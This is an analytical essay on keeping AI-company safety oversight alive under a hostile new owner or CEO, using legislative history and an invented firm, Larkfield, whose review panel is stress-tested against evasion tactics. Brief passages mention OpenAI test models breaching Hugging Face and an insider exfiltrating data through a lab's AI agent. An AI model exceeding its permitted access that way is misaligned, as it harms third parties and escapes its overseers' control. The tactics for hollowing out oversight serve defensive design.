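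In 2026 Congress extended the FISA surveillance power for a few weeks at a time. On June 5 seven Republicans joined Democrats to block a renewal in a Senate procedural vote (CBS News, 2026, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*). On June 11 the House rejected another extension by 198 votes to 218, with 19 Republicans opposed (DeCamp, 2026, *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*). The power lapsed the next day. In early December, renewal was only a possible addition to the year-end package.

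Collection has continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court authorisations stay in force until they expire, and a court reportedly approved the latest for one year in March 2026. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. The continuing authorisations prevented a sudden loss of intelligence but also removed most of the pressure to decide. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no apparent hurry.

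The expiry date helped the critics a great deal, because without it they would have had to repeal the power, probably over a president's veto. But an expired power can come back in a less regulated form. Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. A designer who puts an expiry date on a dangerous permission should also bar managers from granting the same permission under another rule.

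If a safety board's mandate had to have an expiry date, its existing powers could likewise continue for a year after a failed renewal, to give its supporters time to try again.

### Surviving one renewal after another

American states have the most experience of routine expiry dates. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 states followed within five years. These laws typically ended an agency on a set date unless the legislature reviewed and renewed it. In a 1982 survey, Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted sunset laws, found that legislatures had abolished about one in five of the roughly 1,500 agencies that states had reviewed. Many of the abolished agencies were small or inactive boards.

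Reviews also took a lot of legislators' time. Richard Kearney's *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990) found that about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws. Texas kept its process and over more than four decades has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 more.

If one agency in five ends at each review, a typical agency has an 80 per cent chance of surviving any one review, but the risk accumulates. If the result of each review has no effect on the next, the chance of surviving two is 64 per cent, and the chance of surviving four is about 41 per cent.

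Politics rarely works that way, because the same hostile leader may be in charge at several renewals in a row. Suppose a safeguard has a 95 per cent chance of renewal under friendly leaders and a 20 per cent chance under hostile ones, and that one renewal in five falls under hostile leaders. The average is still 80 per cent. But the chance of surviving four renewals depends heavily on how many of them fall in hostile periods:

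| Renewals under hostile leaders | Chance of surviving all four |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| One | 17% |
| Two | 4% |
| Four | 0.2% |

The average is therefore a poor guide for someone designing against a hostile successor. If such a leader is likely to appear, the number of renewals during that leader's time in office matters more. A leader who stays for eight years will face four renewals if they come every two years, but no more than one if they come every ten. Critics of a safeguard can bring the next renewal forward by agreeing to renew it for a shorter time, as critics of Section 702 did with a power they distrusted.

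### The case for letting successors change course

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should expire after about 19 years. He had estimated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within that period, and he thought no generation had the right to bind the next one for longer. Madison replied that as an expiry date approached, "the most violent struggles" would break out between those who wanted to revive the old laws and those who wanted to change them (quoted in Posner and Vermeule, *Legislative Entrenchment*, 2002). The dispute over the cyber law is a mild example of such a struggle.

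Jefferson's concern is sound because safeguards can become outdated, though expiring laws are a clumsy way to address it. A rule that required outside review of every training run above 10²⁶ computing operations might cover the right models today. If better methods later produced equally dangerous models with a tenth as many operations, the rule would miss them while still delaying harmless larger runs. Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its scaling policy.

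People can also capture a safeguard. A safety board might come to favour the methods its members sell, or block rivals of the company where they used to work. If nobody can amend the board's powers, the company has to accept this or bypass the board.

The argument from consent is stronger for governments than for companies. Citizens are born under laws they never approved and cannot easily escape, while a chief executive or an investor can read a company's charter before joining or investing. The consent of people outside the leadership matters too. For example, someone living near a badly run laboratory never agreed to the risk that its next director wants to take.

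### Whether a legislature may bind the next one

Legislative entrenchment means passing a law that a later legislature cannot repeal in the ordinary way. Under the traditional rule in American law, one legislature may not bind its successors. The law professors Posner and Vermeule argued that the courts should drop that rule.

Posner and Vermeule give the example of a law that bans bicycles from a park and allows only a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A later majority might repeal the two-thirds rule by a simple vote and then repeal the ban, so the law must also require a two-thirds majority to repeal the rule itself. Opponents could still try to evade the ban, for example by redefining "bicycle" or telling the police to concentrate on litter. Posner and Vermeule answer that courts and legislatures already deal with evasion of every kind of law.

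Posner and Vermeule compare the lock, which prevents a later legislature from ending a law by voting, to a sunset clause, which prevents it from keeping a law by doing nothing. Because nobody thinks that sunset clauses are unconstitutional, they see no good reason to object to locks. They also imagine a legislature that keeps bicycles out by replacing smooth paths with gravel. Future majorities may dislike the gravel but be unwilling to pay to remove it. Posner and Vermeule ask why a legislature that may impose that cost may not also impose a voting rule.

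One answer is that any later majority willing to pay can remove the gravel, and the price may fall. But the two-thirds rule lets a minority of legislators keep the ban even if removing it would cost nothing.

John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), argued that a measure preventing a successor from acting works like a constitutional restriction, and that the Constitution allows new restrictions only through its amendment process. Posner and Vermeule replied that an entrenched statute is weaker than an amendment, because it cannot give the government new powers or take away constitutional rights. *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) responded by defending the traditional rule against entrenchment, which still stands. Congress therefore cannot pass an AI safety law that a later Congress cannot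 repeal. A company's founders have more freedom, since a charter can require a large majority for its own amendment.

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) questions how much formal entrenchment rules achieve. Politicians also protect their policies by strengthening allies, changing who can vote or moving decisions to courts and agencies. These methods can protect a policy for as long as a formal rule can, but the law mostly doesn't address them. A company could entrench a safety function in a similar way by persuading its insurers to base premiums on the function's reports. A later chief executive could still close the function, but the company would have to pay more for insurance.

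This kind of protection suits a safety function well because a successor can still change course but faces consequences for doing so. But it can be harder to notice and debate than a voting rule. If the insurers stopped caring about the reports, the protection would disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

### Slower ways to change a safeguard

Several options between a permanent lock and an expiry date make a safeguard slower or harder to weaken, and governments have tried all of them.

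| Option | Example | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Required review, no expiry | US air quality standards | Standards stayed in force, but reviews often came late |
| Delayed change | Britain's House of Lords | Slowed governments that insisted, but did not stop them |
| Two votes with an election between them | Swedish constitution | Allowed frequent changes, but not sudden ones |
| Supermajority | US Senate debate rules | A simple majority twice got around the rule |

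The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. If the agency misses the deadline, the old standard remains in force, but it can become badly outdated. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when it adopted one ten times stricter after campaigners had sued and a court had ordered a review. A required review needs someone who can enforce the deadline, and in this case the law let private citizens do it.

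Delayed amendment lets leaders weaken a safeguard, but only after a fixed period. Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its policy in February 2026. If the policy had required a year's delay, the commitment would have applied until February 2027. Staff, trustees and customers would have had time to object, and a leader could not have dropped the commitment in time for an urgent release.

In Britain, the Parliament Act of 1911 let the elected House of Commons pass most bills without the consent of the House of Lords after about two years. One of the seven bills that have become law this way, the Parliament Act of 1949, cut the delay to about one year. The Commons had used the delay procedure to weaken the procedure itself. Posner and Vermeule's self-protecting rule closes this loophole. A company's delay rule should likewise apply to any attempt to shorten the delay.

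Sweden usually changes its constitution by two parliamentary votes with a general election between them. A government that wants to weaken a constitutional safeguard must therefore keep its majority through an election in which voters know about the plan. Sweden has still amended its constitution many times. Denmark also requires a referendum in which at least 40 per cent of eligible voters approve the change, and it has not amended its constitution since 1953.

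Several American states also require two successive legislatures to approve a constitutional amendment. In Pennsylvania, the rule delayed a widely supported change for survivors of child sexual abuse. Officials forgot to advertise the proposal between the two votes, and the process had to start again in 2021.

A company could require two board votes with an annual election of directors between them. This would help most where independent shareholders or trustees choose the directors. It would do little more than add a delay at a company where the founders control the election.

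A supermajority rule lets a minority protect a safeguard, but only if someone enforces the rule. The US Senate's rules required 60 votes to end debate on most nominations, and two-thirds of those voting to end debate on changing the rules. In 2013 Democrats voted 52 to 48 to reinterpret the rule so that a simple majority could end debate on most nominations. In 2017 Republicans did the same for Supreme Court nominations, by the same margin. South Africa's two-thirds rule for removing the Public Protector held up better, partly because courts could enforce it against the legislature.

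Sweden's double vote has the best record of resisting sudden change while allowing considered change, but Swedish governments have rarely been determined to dismantle the safeguards it protects. None of these options has faced a hostile leader at an AI company. Anthropic's failsafe, which is also meant to keep mistakes correctable, has no public record of use.

All of them also slow down improvements unless the rule makes safeguards easier to strengthen than to weaken. A safety policy could let the board add a test or lower a danger threshold on the same day, but require a year's delay to remove a test or raise a threshold. Some changes could both strengthen and weaken the policy, such as replacing five outdated tests with two better ones, and a hostile chief executive would call almost any change an improvement. Someone outside management therefore has to decide which procedure applies,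 and should be able to approve an urgent correction when the old rule is causing danger.

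## Combining the protections and testing the design

A safety function needs several protections at once because each one leaves gaps. For example, a chief executive can leave a seat empty despite a charter lock, and the company can withhold test results from a safety function whose budget is guaranteed. The easiest way to find the gaps that remain between protections is to write a draft and attack it as a hostile successor would.

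Larkfield is an invented AI company that releases a major model about every 110 days, the pace that Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, give for leading developers. Its founders want a safety office that can delay a release even after a new chief executive and a new majority owner arrive. Their lawyers produce this first draft:

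| Term | First draft |
|---|---|
| Legal form | The charter creates the office, and a contract with an outside charity sets out the details |
| Power | A three-member panel runs the office; with all three present, two votes can delay a release for 60 days, once or repeatedly |
| Appointment | The charity appoints members for staggered six-year terms, from candidates the company proposes |
| Dismissal | Only the charity can dismiss a member, and only for misconduct or incapacity |
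| Budget | The company pays the office at least $30 million a year, enough for 40 staff |
| Access | The office receives all relevant test results, and an auditor whom the charity selects must approve them before a release |
| Enforcement | The charity can sue if the company breaks the contract |
| Amendment | Any change to these terms needs the charity's consent |

The draft already avoids some common mistakes. The chief executive cannot dismiss the panel or cut its funding, and a new owner cannot rewrite the charter alone.

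### A successor's plan

An investor then buys 60 per cent of Larkfield, replaces the directors and installs a chief executive who thinks the office is a waste of time. She wants to get around it without openly breaking the contract.

Her first chance comes when a panel member's term ends. She proposes no candidates, so the charity has nobody to appoint and the panel cannot meet. The next model ships on schedule, because the draft permits any release that the panel has not delayed. The two remaining members notice immediately and tell the charity, but the contract sets no deadline for proposing candidates, so the charity can do little. The repaired clause gives the company 30 days to propose candidates, after which the charity may appoint anyone qualified. The departing member stays until then. If members are missing anyway, any remaining member can impose a delay. If the panel has no members,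 Larkfield cannot release anything.

Once the seat is filled, the new directors pass a bylaw limiting panel members to two years, counting time already served, much as Magnum did at Ben & Jerry's. Two of the three members lose their seats that day. They know what has happened but have no right to sue. The charity can sue, but it would have to persuade a court that an eligibility rule amounts to a dismissal, and the company would keep releasing models while the court decided. The charter needs two clauses that the Ben & Jerry's agreement lacked, one exempting sitting members from new eligibility rules and one letting them sue at the company's expense. It should also list every qualification for panel membership and keep members in their seats until a court rules.

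The chief executive next decides that "release" means offering a model to the general public. Larkfield supplies its newest model to 400 businesses as a "research preview" and sets thousands of copies to work unsupervised inside the company. The panel may not find out for weeks, because nobody has to tell it about a model that has not officially been released. Even then, it has no clear power to act, and the charity faces a long lawsuit over the meaning of "release". This gap is serious because a model can do harm before any launch. Not For Private Gain recounts that when OpenAI's test models breached Hugging Face, a week passed before OpenAI realised they were responsible.

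A better clause relies on events that are easy to check. Larkfield would need a 30-day review before letting anyone outside the company or more than 50 employees use a model, and before letting a model act unsupervised with internet access. The panel would settle doubtful cases, and the company could appeal to an arbitrator, who would have 14 days to decide.

To weaken the staff, the chief executive keeps paying the $30 million but freezes hiring across the company and offers the office's best analysts promotions elsewhere. Within nine months the office shrinks from 40 people to 18. The panel sees this, but the charity sees only annual accounts that show a fully funded office. The charity cannot sue, because the contract guarantees only funding. Under the repaired terms, the office does its own hiring, and its review period grows if it has fewer than 30 qualified staff. Work that takes 30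 people 30 days would take 18 people 50 days, so the chief executive has a reason to let the office fill its posts.

The contract should define the office's computing power just as precisely, for example as 2 per cent of the chip-hours that Larkfield used for training in the previous quarter. If Larkfield used 50 million, the office would get 1 million. This would avoid the ambiguity of OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team.

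The chief executive can also limit the panel's evidence by having her lawyers decide which test results are "relevant" and deliver them the evening before the review ends. The panel cannot ask for a test it has never heard of, and the auditor sees the same incomplete file. Only the people who ran the tests are sure to notice what is missing, and they work for her. The office therefore needs direct access to the systems that store test results. The review period should start only when a named executive certifies that the file is complete, and testers need a protected way to tell the charity if it is not. Wide circulation also helps, because any reader might spot an omission. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees.

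Finally, the owner offers the charity $500 million for medical research if it agrees to abolish the panel's power to delay releases. The talks are confidential, so the panel may learn of the deal only after both sides have signed it. The state's attorney general could object, but might decide the research would do more good than keeping that power. The deal defeats every earlier repair because the charity appoints the panel, selects the auditor, brings the lawsuits and approves amendments.

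The founders can make such a deal much harder by dividing these jobs. The charity still appoints the panel, a university selects the auditor, and an engineering society gets the right to sue. Weakening the terms then requires the consent of all three, or of two after a year's public notice. None of them may take money from Larkfield or its owner beyond an endowment that the founders pay at the start.

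The one route still open is for the owner to hire Larkfield's researchers into another of its companies, as Microsoft offered to do with OpenAI's staff in 2023. The contract can require anyone who buys or licenses Larkfield's models to accept the same terms, but it cannot stop people from changing jobs and building new models.

### Why the layers must fail separately

Using several protections in case some fail is called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates its appeal by comparing one technical safety method that has a 1 per cent chance of failure with ten that each have a 10 per cent chance. All ten would fail together only one time in ten billion, provided their failures are independent.

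Larkfield has three ways to stop a release: the panel can delay it, the auditor can refuse approval, and a court can halt it. Suppose each works against a hostile leader 70 per cent of the time. If they are independent, all three fail in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent, of cases. Now suppose the charity controls all three, as in the first draft, and the owner has a 15 per cent chance of winning the charity over and defeating them together. In the other 85 per cent of cases, all three still fail 2.7 per cent of the time, so the chance of total failure is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.027, or about 17 per cent.

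These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they make it possible to compare repairs:

| Arrangement | Chance that every protection fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent protections | 2.7% |
| The same three under one appointer, with a 15% chance of capture | 17.3% |
| A fourth protection added under the same appointer | 15.7% |
| Three protections under one appointer, with the chance of capture halved | 10.0% |
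| Three separate appointers, each with its own 15% chance of capture | 6.6% |

Adding a fourth protection under the same appointer barely helps. Dividing the appointments helps much more, even though each new appointer is as easy to capture as the old one. However, the last figure assumes the appointers are captured independently. If the charity, university and engineering society all depended on the same donor or feared the same government, the risk would be closer to 17 per cent.

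The calculation also assumes that each protection can stop a release alone, but in the first draft the panel needed complete test results to know when to act and the charity's lawsuit to make the company obey. If a safeguard needs three such parts and each works 70 per cent of the time, it succeeds only 34 per cent of the time, and adding another required part would make it weaker.

### Warning signs

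Most of the chief executive's moves would have shown up in simple figures before they did much damage. Larkfield's founders could set thresholds for these figures in advance, while nobody has a reason to weaken them. A reviewer could adjust the values suggested below.

| Sign | Ask for an explanation | Start an outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Time a panel seat is vacant | 30 days | 60 days |
| Spending against plan | Below 90% | Below 75% |
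| Qualified staff, out of 40 planned | Fewer than 36 | Fewer than 30 |
| Late test files or reports | 1 in a quarter | 3 in a quarter, or any more than 14 days late |
| Information requests refused, or unanswered after 10 days | More than 5% | More than 15%, or any about a model under review |
| Releases that the office changed or delayed | None in the last 4 | None in the last 10 |

The office should publish these figures itself every quarter. Two signs in the middle column at once should also trigger an outside review, because otherwise a careful leader could avoid one by keeping every figure just short of the last column.

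The number of releases changed is the closest measure of effective survival, but also the slowest. Suppose the office normally changes one release in four. Even if it is still working well, it has a 32 per cent chance of changing none of the next four. The chance falls to about 6 per cent for ten releases, but ten releases take three years at Larkfield's pace, so reviewers will usually have to act on the other signs first.

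Some pressure never appears in the figures. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with people who test their own companies' AI systems by trying to make them misbehave. One described receiving "subtle directives from various leaders" that the team's way of testing was unsustainable. A reviewer could learn of such pressure by interviewing current staff in private and by interviewing everyone who leaves.

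### Rehearsing an attack

The attack on Larkfield's draft was a simple version of the tabletop exercises that emergency planners widely use, in which people talk through an invented crisis and decide what each would do. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies, most about tabletop exercises. They note that exercises help organisations find gaps in their plans, but that few researchers have studied whether exercises improve performance in real emergencies. Only six of the 15 studies gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria.

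In May and June 2024 the Democracy Futures Project tested institutions against a hostile leader by running five role-playing exercises on how a second Trump administration might use its powers. Nearly 200 people took part, and The Bulwark reports that they included former senior officials from the first Trump administration. An organiser concluded in The New Republic's *I Helped Run “War Games” on Trump’s Plans. They Were Not Reassuring* that "we are not nearly ready". The mass dismissal of inspectors general seven months later fits that warning, but so would many other events. Specific predictions, such as which notice rules a president would ignore and how courts would respond, would test the method much better.

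AI companies have planned drills mainly for accidents. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI made its Preparedness team responsible for managing safety drills, and an earlier version of Anthropic's scaling policy promised procedures for incident scenarios. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes exercises that measure, among other things, how long people take to assess a problem and how well they disclose it. In one of its scenarios, an insider tries to smuggle information out through a laboratory's own AI agent. A hostile chief executive differs from that insider because most of what she does is within her authority.

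*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026) offers a checklist for company boards that grades the assumptions behind a strategy as asserted, unknown or contradicted. It does not claim empirical validation, but the grades also work well for the assumptions behind a safety function. For example, the assumption that the engineering society will sue counts as asserted until the society has a lawyer, a budget and someone who reads the quarterly figures.

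Larkfield could combine these ideas cheaply by paying an experienced company lawyer and a former executive to spend two weeks each year looking for lawful ways to release a model over the panel's objection. The charity, university and engineering society would receive only the information they would have in a real attack. The organisers would record how many days each took to notice the attack and how many more to stop it. The exercise can show that a clause is weak, but not that the people defending it would stay firm if their jobs or a $500 million gift were at stake.

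### What audits can check

Unlike an exercise, which tests what might happen, an audit checks what is happening now. Many large companies have an internal audit team that examines how they manage risk and reports to the board instead of to senior managers. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies should have one too. The article cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These links are mostly associations, and may arise because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors. Schuett also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence the team.

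For Larkfield, the bigger problem is that the new owner has replaced the board. Internal auditors could warn a sound board that the chief executive was hollowing out the office, but the new directors want her to do it. The auditors' reports should therefore also go to the charity, university and engineering society.

Gomez and colleagues compare audits of AI models, of the systems around them, and of governance, including who can approve or override a release. Governance audits are the cheapest and least disruptive, and their findings stay valid longest, but they can miss what happens in practice. The credit agency Equifax had documented procedures for managing risk in 2017, yet attackers exploited a flaw that it knew about and had not fixed. A yearly audit at Larkfield would come after about three releases, while the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks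 and could finish before the next release.

An audit can also be too narrow. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes checking whether a company follows its safety policy from judging whether the policy is good enough. Larkfield might pass the first kind of review after narrowing the meaning of "release", because it would still be following the rule under its new interpretation. In its policy, Anthropic promises a compliance review about once a year, limited to whether the company followed its main procedures. The policy separately provides for outside experts to comment publicly on some risk reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve those experts, who may not have a financial interest in the company.

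*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. The paper places the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, which is a serious limitation when the company's leader may be hiding something. It also recommends that findings expire when the facts behind them change. At Larkfield, a change of chief executive or majority owner should cancel the last governance audit and trigger a new one.

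The strongest evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. This gave the auditors a reason to please the plants. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Half kept the usual system. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other half, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a second team repeat a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

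Under the usual system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new rules cut these false reports by 80 per cent, and the plants subject to them polluted less. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, where someone else chose and paid them. This is good evidence that the character of the people in charge is not the only thing that matters.

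The researchers changed several rules together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether an AI model is safe, and the state regulator supported the experiment. Larkfield could still copy most of the design by assigning auditors at random from an approved list, paying them from the university's endowment and having a second firm repeat one audit in five.

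### What strong protection costs

Reviews slow a company down even when they find nothing. If Larkfield could not do other useful work during its 30-day reviews, the gap between releases would grow from 110 days to 140, and the company would release about 2.6 major models a year instead of 3.3. Starting the review during development would recover some of that time.

The office will also delay safe models. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that the office stops 80 per cent of the dangerous ones but also delays 10 per cent of the safe ones. It would make 4 correct delays and between 9 and 10 wrong ones, so about 70 per cent of its delays would be mistakes. If each delay cost $50 million, the total of about $675 million would be worth paying if each dangerous release the office stopped would have caused more than about $170 million of harm. But Larkfield would pay for the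 delays while the public received much of the benefit, so even a fair-minded chief executive might come to resent the office.

Larkfield can limit these mistakes without letting her overrule the panel. The first draft let the panel repeat delays indefinitely. A better rule would end a delay after 120 days unless an independent arbitrator found that the panel still had reasonable grounds for it. The panel should also publish its reasons, with dangerous details removed, so that outsiders can see whether it keeps making the same error.

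Some delays help the company too. Schuett notes that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits could make investors more confident. But investors may welcome an auditor's report and still dislike a panel that can stop a product they have paid for. Anthropic raised money at a very high valuation despite its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but few companies are in such demand among investors.

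The cost to Larkfield's founders would depend on how much the office lowered investors' valuation of the company. Suppose the founders want to raise $1 billion, and the company would be worth $10 billion without the office, including the new money. They would have to sell 10 per cent of it. A 5 per cent cut in the valuation would raise that to about 10.5 per cent, and a 30 per cent cut would raise it to about 14.3 per cent. Some investors would refuse to buy at any price. Founders will probably get better terms while several investors are competing for shares than when the company urgently needs cash, so they should settle the office's powers early.
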